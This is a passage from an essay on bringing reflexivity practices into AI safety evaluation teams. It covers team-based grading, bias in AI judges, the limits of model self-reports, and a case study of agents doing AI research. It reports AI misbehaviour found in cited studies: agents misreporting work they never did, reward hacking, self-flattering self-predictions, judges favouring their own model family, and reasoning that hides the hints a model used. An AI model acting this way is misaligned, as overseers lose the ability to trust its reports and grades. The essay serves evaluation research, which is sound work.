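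Repeating the evaluation also fails to reveal a bias that all the teams share. Suppose an attacker with an expensive software tool could get the model to complete 70% of the tasks, but Oslo, Nairobi and Toronto all decided that the tool was too expensive. Their average of 51% would be 19 points too low, but the variance between their scores would not reveal the error. If all three had scored 51%, their results would have looked more reliable but been just as wrong. Harding makes the same point about values that a whole community holds.

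Self-description doesn't solve this problem either, because people rarely mention an assumption that everyone around them shares. A fourth team would help most if it came from a different background, such as a group that investigates real cyberattacks. Its members might know that criminals had been buying the tool for months.

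## Evaluation teams and the limits of the single-researcher model

Joan Petrie could write her positionality statement because she had prompted the model herself and decided when to give up on each task. In a large evaluation, there may be no one who knows that much. One group designs the tasks, another runs them, an AI model grades the replies, and the person who writes the report may not have seen any of this.

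Most reflexive practices come from studies in which one researcher did everything. *Examining What We Know in Relation to How We Know It* (Rankl, Johnson and Vindrola-Padros, 2021) calls this researcher the "lone ranger" and reports finding little published work on reflexivity in teams. *Distributing Reflexivity through Co-laborative Ethnography* (Bieler, Bister and colleagues, 2021) observes that researchers have mostly regarded reflexivity as a mental capacity of the individual ethnographer.

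### What the usual practices assume

According to Trundle, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Mirror*, qualitative researchers' reflexivity often depends on a set of assumptions about reflexivity itself. Five assumptions about the researcher cause trouble in AI evaluations:

| Assumption | A lone interviewer | A team testing a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| One person meets the data | Conducts every interview | Software runs thousands of attempts, and people read some of them |
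| The same person interprets it | Reads the transcripts and settles on themes | A model marks the replies, and analysts work from the marks |
| The same person writes the account | Writes the paper | A writer drafts from summaries, and managers, lawyers and the developer may ask for changes |
| That person can speak candidly | Risks some embarrassment | Has an employer, a contract and security rules to consider |
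| That person is human | Can describe a career and answer questions about it | May be a grading model, whose description of itself may be wrong |

Plenty of qualitative research doesn't meet these assumptions either, since interviewers hire transcribers and students have supervisors. Evaluations also vary, and two people who spend a week questioning a chatbot by hand are much closer to the lone interviewer than to a company with a testing department.

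The usual practices become less useful as more people share the work. Petrie's journal can only record decisions she saw. If 40 people work on an evaluation, a personal statement from each won't help a reader who can't tell which people chose the tasks.

### Divided labour and divided knowledge

*Knowledge Once Divided Can Be Hard to Put Together Again* (Mauthner and Doucet, 2008) makes the main argument against dividing research this way. It describes a division of labour that was becoming normal in British and North American social science. Researchers on short contracts did most of the fieldwork, while the senior researchers who held the grant managed the project and often made the final interpretation.

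Each team member learns things from their own task that mostly don't reach the others. An interviewer sends the recording to a typist, and the team then works from a transcript that leaves out gestures, the setting, and how the interviewer and interviewee got on. Interviewers seldom brief their colleagues in detail, and their notes may only be reminders to themselves. The senior researchers then have to interpret the transcript without much of the context needed to understand it.

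The anthropologist Rosalie Wax, whom Mauthner and Doucet quote, was tempted to let younger assistants make the long drives to visit Native American mothers. Circumstances forced her to do many of the visits herself, and she was grateful when she wrote the report, because the field notes contained many remarks that would have made no sense to her if she had not made those visits.

Differences in status make the problem harder to notice. Mauthner and Doucet argue that teams treat fieldwork as mechanical data collection and the senior researcher's distance from it as objectivity. If the interviewers' knowledge counts only as background, nobody thinks anything is missing.

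Whether this objection is serious depends partly on one's view of knowledge. If the meaning is already in the data, one group can collect the data and another can analyze it. Mauthner and Doucet think meaning arises in the encounter between researcher and participant, so people who were not there lack part of the evidence.

AI evaluations divide the labour into even more stages:

| Role | What this person learns | What can go wrong if nobody else knows |
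|---|---|---|
| Task designer | Which parts of the threat the tasks leave out, and which tasks are faulty | Readers take a score on part of the threat for a score on all of it |
| Person running the tests | How the model failed, and when the software was at fault | A crashed server counts as the model's failure |
| Grader | Which replies were borderline | Close decisions look like clear ones |
| Report writer | Which cautions disappeared between drafts | A guess becomes a finding |
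| Manager who approves the report | Deadlines, and the developer's objections | Readers can't tell a scientific change from a commercial one |

Suppose Petrie's organisation repeats its hacking test with 200 tasks and gives each job to a different person. The task designer knows that 30 of the tasks need a tool that the test software doesn't yet include. The person running the tests records that the model failed all 30, and the grader confirms the failures. The model completes 60 of the other 170 tasks. All the records are accurate, including the writer's reported result of 60 out of 200, or 30%, but the model completed 35% of the tasks it had any chance of completing.

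Mauthner and Doucet's argument is weaker for AI in one respect, because a model's reply is already text and saving it loses much less than transcribing a conversation does. The saved text mostly lacks context about the test and the people running it, such as why someone stopped testing or what they suspected but didn't check.

Mauthner and Doucet would prefer all team members to take part in every stage. That would rule out blind grading, a benefit of dividing the work that their argument doesn't consider. A grader who doesn't know which company made the model can't favour that company. A team can keep most of the benefits of both approaches by having graders work separately and finalise their marks before everyone meets to discuss what the marks mean.

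Better notes would also help, but Mauthner and Doucet think notes will always be second best, because people can't write down everything they learn by being present. This is a reason for report writers to do a little of the testing themselves. A writer who had run five tasks and read 20 randomly chosen transcripts would probably have noticed the missing tool.

Readers also need to know who did what. Mauthner and Doucet mention that the journal *Nature* had begun encouraging authors to specify each co-author's tasks, while social science journals did not require it. An audit report could list tasks by role, including those of the people who approved the report as well as those who did the testing.

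Mauthner and Doucet admit that researchers know little about what happens inside teams, and that it was still unclear how far this division of labour had spread. They also accept that it may suit some types of research. It probably suits tests in which software checks whether the model found a hidden password, but judging whether a model was trying to deceive someone is much more like conducting an interview.

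### Methods for reflecting as a team

Some qualitative teams have adapted reflexivity by writing about themselves and discussing what they wrote together. Barry and colleagues described a well-known version in *Using Reflexivity to Optimize Teamwork in Qualitative Research* (1999). *Mapping Educational uncertainty stimuli to support health professions educators* (2024) reports using it. Before collecting any data, all the authors shared their experience, disciplines and research interests, and reflected on their strengths and weaknesses in relation to the topic and method. Their views of research ranged from strongly quantitative to interpretive, which could have caused confusion later. But all of them were academics who taught students, so the team had no outsider to question what teachers take for granted.

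Each member of an evaluation team could write a page about their relevant experience and what they think a real attacker would do, and add their forecast from the decision log. The team could then discuss where the pages differ. The exercise could fit in an afternoon.

Rankl and colleagues developed a longer process while studying how British health workers experienced the COVID-19 pandemic. Their team grew quickly, at one point to 23 researchers from five universities, with four groups collecting data and nine analysing it. They set aside time in every meeting to discuss problems and limitations, and circulated detailed notes afterwards.

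A junior researcher then talked to team members individually, using 13 open questions that she had helped the two co-directors write. The team chose her because she had spent less time with it than the others. She promised anonymity and removed identifying details from her findings before sharing them, first with the co-directors and later with the whole team. Fifteen of the 26 people involved in the COVID-19 research took part, seven senior and eight junior.

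Many of them pointed out that most of the health workers interviewed so far were white, in higher-grade jobs, and employed by well-funded NHS organisations in London. The team had recruited in a hurry, mostly through its own contacts. It also hadn't collected full demographic information, so its early interpretations did not allow for this gap in the sample. Because interviewing was still going on, the team could add questions about gender, race and ethnicity, include a community care organisation, and look for more non-white and lower-grade staff.

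Positionality statements rarely achieve this much, because authors usually write them when it is too late to change the data. But the case doesn't prove that the conversations were necessary, because a simple table of interviewees' jobs and ethnicities would have exposed the same gap. Rankl and colleagues also partly credit the team's size and diversity, and its habit of analysing interviews while still conducting them. Nobody knows what the 11 people who didn't take part would have mentioned.

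In the conversations, a few junior researchers also said they had felt overwhelmed and wanted more training or support. An evaluation team should treat such comments as evidence about its results as well as its morale, since an untrained tester may elicit much less of what a model can do.

Most of the 13 questions concerned people's roles and their experience of the team, and only two asked directly about the design of the studies. Evaluators would do better to reverse the balance, with questions such as these:

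- What do you know about this test that a reader of the report won't?
- Where did you follow an instruction that you thought was wrong?
- Which surprising results did we check, and which expected ones did we accept without checking?
- What would an attacker try that we didn't?
- Which sentence in the draft would you refuse to sign?

Rankl and colleagues warn that they have tried their model only on their own team, whose members were already inclined to collaborate. Many had also trained in social science and understood why reflexivity might be useful. Rankl and colleagues expect that a team made up mainly of clinicians might find the exercise time-consuming, and a team of engineers might well react the same way. Anonymity is also hard to protect in a small team. In a team of five, everyone will recognise the one person who complained about the grading rule, so a small team might need an outside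 interviewer who reports only the points that affect the result.

The team in London described its hierarchy as flat, though the co-directors settled disputes that discussion could not resolve. Reflection is more awkward in a team with a steep hierarchy. In *Passible polyphony*, Wisselink, Bos and colleagues (2025) analysed their own experience as five Dutch psychiatry researchers from different research traditions and career stages. Their project belonged to a movement to put everyone involved in research on more equal terms, but academic psychiatry remains hierarchical. They describe ambiguities about power, much emotional work, and "often disharmonious interactions".

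Evaluation organisations may have similar difficulties if the person who leads the discussion also decides on promotions. A senior manager could help by staying out of the first meeting and reading the notes instead. A team that reports entirely harmonious reflexive discussions may just have avoided the difficult subjects.

### Agreement, deference and dissent

In *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, Halpin (2025) disputes the common belief that an analysis becomes more rigorous when several people do it together. The argument concerns coding, in which researchers label passages of text, much as graders mark a model's replies.

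Halpin gives examples from his own projects. In a study of education for patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, a senior qualitative researcher and a medical illustrator coded interviews together. The illustrator had useful insights but often deferred to the researcher, and the results tended to reflect the researcher's interpretations. In another study, about recruiting pregnant women through online patient portals, coders from different disciplines would give way on one passage to gain support on another, and the team rarely recorded these exchanges.

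Deference can make a team look more reliable while making it less accurate. Suppose that three graders each misjudge 20% of a model's replies, that their mistakes are independent, and that the majority decides. The chance that at least two of them are wrong about a reply is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The team therefore gets about 10% of the replies wrong, and all three graders agree on only 52%. If the two junior graders instead copy the senior one, all three agree every time, but the team gets 20% wrong. If the two teams published only their rates of agreement, readers would trust the less accurate team more.

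Halpin recommends that coders write down their interpretations separately before meeting, then compare them without names attached. Teams can also rotate the discussion leader, appoint someone to argue against the emerging view, record disagreements, and return to difficult ones after a break. An outside reviewer can look for signs of trading. Halpin bases this advice on experience and earlier research, including psychological experiments on conformity, but does not test whether it produces better analyses. Appointing someone to disagree may be one of the weaker suggestions, because colleagues can easily ignore objections they know are part of a role. Writing interpretations separately takes almost no extra effort and directly prevents the copying in the example above.

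Halpin also doubts that agreement is the right goal, since qualitative researchers often think that a text can support several good interpretations. Only some questions in a safety evaluation are open to interpretation in this way. Two graders who disagree about whether a model gained control of a server should look again, because that question has a right answer. But whether a misleading reply counts as deception depends partly on the definition. If careful graders still disagree after discussing it, the definition doesn't settle the question, and the report should give both results. For example, it might say that 12 of 300 replies (4%) were deceptive under a narrow definition and 27 (9%) under a broad one.

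Some published studies reject consensus as a goal. *Creating a culture, not just a space*, a 2025 study of reflective practice groups in mental health wards, says its authors analysed the data together to reach a more nuanced interpretation, not to agree on one. Two were recent master's graduates who had never worked on such wards. Their supervisors were two consultant psychologists, one the head of psychology for inpatient services at a London NHS trust. The team had a good mixture of knowledge, but the passage on reflexivity doesn't mention any disagreements between the graduates and their supervisors, so readers can't tell whether the graduates felt able to contradict them.

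An evaluation team usually needs a single conclusion, because a developer has to decide whether to release the model. The team can still show how it reached that conclusion by reporting how often the graders agreed before they talked, how many ratings they changed afterwards, and in which direction. If 18 of 20 changes were from "dangerous" to "safe", a reader would want to know what persuaded the graders.

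For the overall judgment, evaluators could borrow an idea from appeal courts. In many countries, judges who disagree with a ruling publish their reasons beside it. Petrie's team might conclude that its model poses a low risk, and then add the following:

> Ruth Lindqvist accepts the score of seven out of 20 but considers the risk moderate. The model completed two more tasks when we doubled our effort, and a real attacker would persist longer. She would change her mind if ten times the effort produced no further successes.

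This is much more informative than a note that some team members disagreed, because readers learn what Lindqvist's opinion depends on and how to test it.

If a team publishes its dissent, a developer could quote the most reassuring member and a critic could quote the most alarmed. Teams can limit this by publishing only disagreements that would change a risk rating or a main finding, and leaving the rest in the decision log.

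### Organisations as holders of a position

Recording dissent is useful only if the organisation allows it. A lone researcher can usually admit a mistake freely, but an evaluator may need permission from an employer, and the employer may have agreed terms with the developer about what it can publish.

Organisations therefore need to describe their own positions, which can differ from those of their staff. Suppose nobody in Petrie's team owns shares in an AI company, but half of the organisation's projects rely on access that this developer provides. Every team member could truthfully declare no conflict of interest, and readers would never learn about the main pressure on the result.

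In *Organizational Identity and Positionality in Randomized Control Trials* (2022), the political scientists Haas, Haenschen and colleagues extend positionality to organisations involved in field experiments, which test an intervention in ordinary life. They cite an experiment that found that emails from official sources can increase election turnout. The sender was part of what the experiment tested, so the same email from a charity or a political party might have had a different effect.

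The evaluator's name could also affect an AI model, since a prompt or folder name that mentions a well-known testing organisation is another clue that the model is being tested. Evaluators can check for this by running some tasks with the name and some without it.

An organisation's goals are probably a more common influence than its name. Haas (2022) notes in *Be Explicit* that people widely expect mismatched goals to cause trouble for researchers, their partner organisations and study participants. Yet hardly anyone asks collaborators what their goals are, which makes mismatches and their effects hard to identify.

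Before testing starts in an AI evaluation, the developer, the evaluator and any funder could easily each write down what they want from it, without seeing the others' answers. The developer might want to release the model in June. The evaluator might want to find something important enough to publish and to keep its access for next year. These goals are legitimate, but a June deadline could lead the team to stop testing early, and the wish for an important finding could lead it to dwell on the most alarming transcript.

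An organisation's own statement in an audit report should explain what the organisation would gain or lose from each possible result, and who inside it could change the conclusion. It should also mention any public commitments that could make a result embarrassing for the organisation. A reassuring result may be awkward for an organisation that has campaigned for stricter AI laws, just as an alarming one is awkward for the developer. An organisation with no such stake can say so in one sentence.

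Organisations could also reflect together. Miceli and colleagues wanted the companies that produce a dataset to pass a shared document between them. Bieler and colleagues describe three ways to practise reflexivity jointly, based on ten years of research with partners in social psychiatry and mental health care. A developer and its evaluator have more reason to withhold information from each other than those partners did, and their lawyers might object, so separate statements are a more realistic start.

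### Asking an AI grader about itself

A grading model may make more judgments in an evaluation than all the people involved combined. Models' descriptions of themselves are often inaccurate, so asking the model about its biases, the obvious way to extend positionality to it, is unreliable.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They ran nine evaluations, covering behaviours such as reward hacking and lying under pressure, on 12 model set-ups from six developers. To test sycophancy, they measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, in each of many academic subjects, and then asked the model how often it would do so. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would never give in on any subject.

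The table shows how well different predictions matched a model's actual behaviour, averaged across models and evaluations. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
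| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models evidently know something about how AI systems behave, but little about how they differ from other systems. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. For harmful behaviour, models' estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at identifying their own tendencies. None of the nine evaluations involved grading, so models could conceivably know more about their habits as graders, but evaluators have no good reason to assume they do.

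Other researchers have found some accurate self-reports. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted known patterns into models' internal activity and checked whether the models' self-reports reflected them. Sometimes they did, though the models often added details that nobody could verify and that may have been invented. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that models can begin to describe their preferences accurately after long training on a decision task, even without being trained to describe themselves. In that restricted setting, researchers could tell which models' descriptions were accurate by examining the models' internal workings. Such a check could eventually make a grader's self-description useful.

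Accurate reports may also have simpler explanations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to give random weights to different features of a choice. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights they used. However, the training may have taught the models a fact about themselves, which they later repeated without observing how they were deciding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the evidence for privileged access is mixed. For instance, models given a hint about the right answer often used it but usually did not mention it in their written reasoning.

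People's accounts of themselves aren't fully reliable either. The same survey cites experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. But with a grading model, unlike with Petrie, evaluators can submit the same reply a thousand times, change one detail, and see whether the mark changes, so they have much less need to rely on what the model reports about itself.

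### What to document about an AI grader

A report can describe a grading model's position through facts that other people can check:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model and maker | The exact version, and whether the same company made the model under test |
| Instructions | The full prompt, the definition of success, the settings, and the order in which the grader saw any answers that it compared |
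| Agreement with people | Results on a random sample, with errors in each direction and how often the people agreed with one another |
| Preference for related models | The difference between this grader's marks and outside graders' marks for the same replies |
| Human changes | How many marks people checked, and how many they changed |

A single figure for agreement with people can hide which mistakes a grader makes. Suppose human experts consider 30 of 100 replies dangerous, and two graders each agree with the experts on 90. The first grader's ten mistakes are all dangerous replies that it marked safe, so it reports 20 dangerous replies. The second grader's ten mistakes are all safe replies that it marked dangerous, so it reports 40. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) gives a similar warning, based on a comparison of four AI judges. Three had a bias related to response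 length and one did not, a difference that a general measure of accuracy could easily obscure.

Human judgments may be an uncertain standard. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had researchers choose the better of two answers in 400 cases, with ties allowed. The two researchers whose labels they kept agreed on only 266 cases. On those, a panel of AI judges matched the human choice 57% of the time, compared with 42% for a judge that always gave the most common verdict.

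Awuni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI judges favour models from their own family, meaning models that the same developer released under the same name. They used four families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. For each of 194 prompts, four judges compared all six pairs of families twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge marked its own answers.

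The natural way to look for bias is to compare how often a judge supports its own family with how often it supports the others. By that measure Qwen seems heavily biased, by 16 percentage points, and Yi not at all. But Qwen's answers were the best in the group and Yi's were the worst, so a fair judge would also have preferred Qwen. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' support for the same family:

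| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

(The first difference is 3.4, not 3.3, because of rounding.) Yi's judge favours its own family as much as Qwen's does. Familiarity may partly explain this, since text from their own family was easier for judges to predict, and allowing for this reduced the effect by 61%.

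An average preference of 6.7 points matters because it is bigger than most of the gaps between neighbouring models near the top of a well-known leaderboard. The make-up of the panel also changed the winner in 18.5% of comparisons, relative to a panel that balanced the families. The order of the answers had a separate and larger effect, as judges chose a different winner in 55% of cases after the researchers swapped the two answers.

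These were older open-weight models, but the problem has not gone away. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) found that AI judges of medical answers ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did. Removing the detailed marking guide did not weaken this preference. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced it by about 8%, although the researchers had expected it to grow. Hiding the models' names therefore does very little to reduce the preference.

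Evaluators can't apply a standard correction for judges' preference for their own model family either. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on Qwen's answers than the other judges were. Qwen had clearly favoured its own family in Awuni and colleagues' tests. The preference seems to vary with the task and the model version, so evaluators have to measure it in each evaluation.

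In most of this research, judges chose the better answer, whereas a safety grader often has to decide whether a single reply is dangerous. A preference for familiar text might affect that decision less, or it might lead a grader to excuse replies that resemble its own. A developer that uses its own model as a grader can find out by having people and at least one unrelated model grade the same random sample of replies. If the developer doesn't want to send dangerous or confidential replies to a competitor's servers, it can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

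### When AI assists the auditors

AI models now also suggest tests and write up the findings. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 71 auditors tried to make AI shopping assistants behave harmfully. Each person worked both with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested prompts, another pointed out possible failures, and a third drafted the report. The auditors were supposed to have the final say on what counted as a failure and what to submit.

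With this help, the average rate of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks. A report on these assistants would therefore have to explain what help the auditors had. Otherwise, readers might think one product was three times as vulnerable as another when only the auditors' tools differed. The agents' suggestions introduced people to new strategies but could also narrow what they tried next.

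People often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with few changes. The design gave auditors the final judgment, but in practice the agents did much of the judging. This deference is harder to notice than a junior colleague's because the report carries a human name.

A report could state how many of the AI's draft assessments the auditors changed, but a low number could mean either that the AI was right or that the auditors weren't paying attention. To help tell which, a team could put deliberate errors in some drafts, warn the auditors that it has done so, and count how many they catch. If they find only four of 20, their approval of the other drafts is weak evidence that those drafts are correct.

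Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who work on responsible AI in industry. The interviewees wanted to know what an audit had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after fixing the problem. They also thought somebody should evaluate the auditing agents. Three of the paper's eight authors worked for eBay. This gave the team direct knowledge of online shopping, but it also means the team's view of what makes an audit useful may partly be that of a company receiving one.

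Using more agents to evaluate the agents would raise the same problem again, so at some point people have to do the evaluation themselves. They could read 100 random transcripts and look for failures without seeing the agents' assessments. If they found six failures that the agents had missed, the report could give that number and name the people who read the transcripts.

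## The practices applied to one published evaluation

Joan Petrie is fictional, so her records contained whatever each example needed, but published evaluations have gaps. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can do original research on AI, as many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume they soon will. The study is a good test case because the researchers were unusually open about their own views and the graders had already written their own answers to the questions the agents were given.

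### What the researchers did and found

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the main question of a good unpublished study, so it can't have seen the answer. It then writes its own paper, which the original researchers grade.

The researchers used two studies submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One is about whether developers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other is about a detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. The detector should raise an alarm when new data makes the model less accurate, but not when the data has changed harmlessly.

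Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had thousands of dollars to spend and five days to work, which the researchers later extended to six. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most technical problems without help, but neither made much progress on its question. On a scale from 1 to 6, where acceptance requires at least a 4, the personality paper got 2 and the detector paper got 1.

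The agents gave up on good ideas too early. The one studying personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, both agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of trying something new. Both finished with more than half of their model-usage budget unused.

The researchers then repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw many of the same failures. The two reviews they published cover only the Claude papers.

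### The passage with its fields filled in

A passage on the evaluators' position could have eight fields. The version below uses only public documents and leaves a gap where they contain no answer. The "core team" is the five people who led the work: Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz, Rabanser and Narayanan.

| Field | Public answer | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed, ran, graded and wrote | Kapoor and Narayanan conceived the project, with contributions from Ududec and Dubois. Kirgis and Schwartz built the agents and led the analysis of their logs. Africa, Voudouris, Nguyen and Rabanser, who all worked on the original studies, reviewed the agents' papers. Kapoor and Kirgis drafted the report. | None |
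| Stake in the outcome | Some of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to come soon. The reviewers had written rival papers. | Financial interests in AI companies; the reviewers' views on automated research |
| Results expected beforehand | Twelve collaborators gave a median chance of 30% that the reviewers would accept a paper. | The core team's forecasts; the individual reviewers' forecasts |
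| Funding and access terms | Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences funded the work. OpenAI gave free use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in AI research Anthropic had limited. | Any conditions attached, such as a right to see drafts |
| Decisions changed during the work | After trial runs, the team changed the model, raised its reasoning effort and set a minimum time for exploration. In the main runs, it fixed a software bug, added a day and asked for clearer writing. | None |
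| Disagreement | Coauthors disagreed about why the agents failed. | How many took each view; whether the reviewers agreed on the scores |
| Measured evaluator effect | | The whole field |
| What is withheld and why | The team released the reviews, survey responses, agents' files and run logs. | Whether readers can see the original detector study |

Most of these answers come from the paper. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) add in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the idea for the method came from coauthors at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute therefore helped shape the method and also supplied two of the judges, Africa and Voudouris.

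All eight fields apply to this evaluation. The public record answers two completely and five partially, and leaves one blank. The share answered is 25% if only complete answers count, 88% if partial answers count in full, and about 56% if they count as half, or (2 + 5 × ½) ÷ 8. This is the same kind of calculation as the reporting score for annotators, and it weights every field equally. A blank about loan terms for a computer would lower the score as much as a blank about the judges' impartiality, so a reader needs the list of blanks more than the percentage.

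### Judges with their own solution

The empty field is the one most likely to change how a reader interprets the result. The judges knew these questions better than almost anyone, but they had spent months on a particular way of answering them and might have marked the agents down for choosing a different one.

Scientists do seem to have this preference. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports that 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers, and gave better ratings to ideas that resembled their own. That could partly be sound judgment, since researchers presumably pursue ideas they have reason to think will work. Rating a short idea also differs from reviewing a finished paper. But the same pattern may be present in the shadow evaluation, where both sets of judges found the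 agents' first hypotheses reasonable and interesting, and noted that these hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

Africa's review of the personality paper contains more direct evidence. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", an aside that Africa would have left out of a formal review. The agent had never seen that paper. Its instructions did ask for traits that could be combined and for a test of their effect on other behaviour, so Africa may have been complaining about a real failure to follow them. Still, the remark shows that Africa had the original study in mind while judging the new one.

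Nguyen's familiarity with the question also helped. The detector agent had tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen knew from experience that the tested signals fail, so he or she could confirm that result and still reject the general conclusion. An outside reviewer might have needed weeks to learn that those signals fail. It would help to know whether the original detector study had found a signal that works, because then Nguyen would have known the agent's conclusion was false. Kirgis and colleagues cite a public version of the personality study but not of the detector study.

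Bias alone probably didn't cause the rejections, because it would have had to lower one score by two points and the other by three. AI reviewers, which had no study of their own to defend, raised many of the same criticisms. The agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, though one outside AI tool did recommend accepting early drafts. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, over the limit of nine, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

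Two later evaluations that depended less on the judges' taste also found that agents fell short. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Agents were scored on how much their method improved a model's performance, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. That score didn't depend on anyone's preference for an approach, but someone had to choose the human method for comparison, and choosing one with a smaller gain would have made the agents look better.

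*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a compromise between measurement and free judgment. Scientists at US national laboratories each proposed an unpublished follow-up to their own work and listed conditions that any good paper on it must meet. None of the 135 papers that AI agents wrote met all the conditions for its proposal. Scientists could still write their favourite solution into the conditions, but readers could then see that they had done so.

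So the overall verdict on the agents seems safe. The explanation for it is less so, because Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures partly to a lack of creativity, which is harder to judge than whether a paper deserves acceptance. They could have summarised the problem in a paragraph like this:

The four reviewers had worked on their own answers to these questions, and one of them, Rabanser, also belongs to the team that ran this evaluation. They may have scored the agents' papers too low because the agents took a different approach. AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms but were less severe. No outside expert scored the papers, so the size of any bias is unknown.

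Rabanser's double role appears in the list of author contributions at the end of the paper but not in the section on potential biases. A reader who knows only that "the original authors" did the grading might assume that all the graders were outsiders. Four people reviewed the papers, but the appendix has only two reviews, each with one score, so it is also unclear how much Rabanser influenced either one.

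### Other blanks

The core team's missing forecasts matter because its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. According to a *Nature* news story, which Huxiu republished in Chinese as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), Kapoor acknowledges being sceptical about AI but says the team tried to give the agents a fair chance. The recorded changes support that claim, since the extra day, the higher reasoning effort and the request for clearer writing should all have helped the agents.

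Numerical forecasts would also have let readers work out how much the result should change anyone's mind. Suppose that someone gives each paper the same chance of acceptance and treats the two outcomes as independent. The chance that the judges reject both is then

(1 − p)²

where p is the chance of acceptance. At the survey's median of 30%, this is 0.7², or 49%, so the result was about as likely as a coin landing heads. A sceptic who had said 10% would have expected two rejections 81% of the time, and an optimist who had said 60% would have expected them 16% of the time. The result therefore favours the sceptic over the optimist by about five to one. Since the same model wrote both papers, the outcomes weren't really independent, and the true ratio is probably smaller.

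The core team would have needed to write its forecasts before the trial runs, because by the time the main runs started, its members had already watched agents fail at both tasks with a lower reasoning effort. Africa and Voudouris did make forecasts in the survey, which they answered before they graded anything, but the paper's table combines their answers with everyone else's. If either had predicted near-certain failure, readers might view the score of 2 a little more warily.

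The entry on disagreement would be more useful if it included the number of coauthors who held each view. Coauthors who saw the same logs blamed different things, including poor reasoning and an inability to abandon an early belief. Kapoor told *Nature* that several coauthors were more optimistic about the technology and rejected the view that the agents lacked originality. A reader could treat the paper's explanation as close to a consensus if three of the 24 coauthors disagreed with it, but not if 12 did.

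One disagreement affects a finding about safety. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score. They counted only cases where a paper misled the AI reviewer into approving an attractive but unsupported result, while some collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result was similar to cheating. Welleck's team found a much worse record. In their study, 114 of 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because agents described work they had never done or gave numbers that contradicted their own records.

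Different tasks, models, software or definitions could explain the contrast. The team's expectations are a less likely explanation, because seven of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would report results selectively. However, Kirgis and colleagues admit that people reading logs may more readily notice the failures they expect. Readers could learn more if a second group searched the same logs using Welleck's definition.

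The other omissions seem less important. If OpenAI had a right to see drafts, that would be worth disclosing, but its model did badly in the published paper, so there is little sign that the company softened the findings. Financial interests could matter more, since someone who owns shares in an AI company might want the agents to succeed. Neither the section on bias nor the note on funding mentions such interests, though a single sentence could have ruled them out.

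Cong Lu, who was not on the team, also questioned how far the result applies, telling *Nature* that the agents needed stricter guidance and that a more constraining set-up would easily solve some of their problems. Lu has a stake too, having helped create an earlier automated researcher called the AI Scientist. Of the 12 people surveyed beforehand, three thought better software could fix a failure and eight thought it might. The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol makes it less likely that the software caused the failure, but the team admits it spent less time on the software for that run.

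### What each field would cost

The rough estimates below are for a project of this size, with 24 coauthors, and assume that the team plans the passage before starting work. An audit inside a developer would need more time for legal review.

| Field | Time | Confidentiality | Personal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did what | 1 hour | Little | Low, since the names are already public |
| Stake | 4 hours, or ten minutes per coauthor | Little | High for finances, moderate for beliefs |
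| Expected results | 1.5 hours for the six core members and reviewers whom the survey missed | None if published afterwards | Moderate, because forecasts can be embarrassingly wrong |
| Funding and access | 2 hours, plus any wait for permission | Moderate, since contracts may be private | Low |
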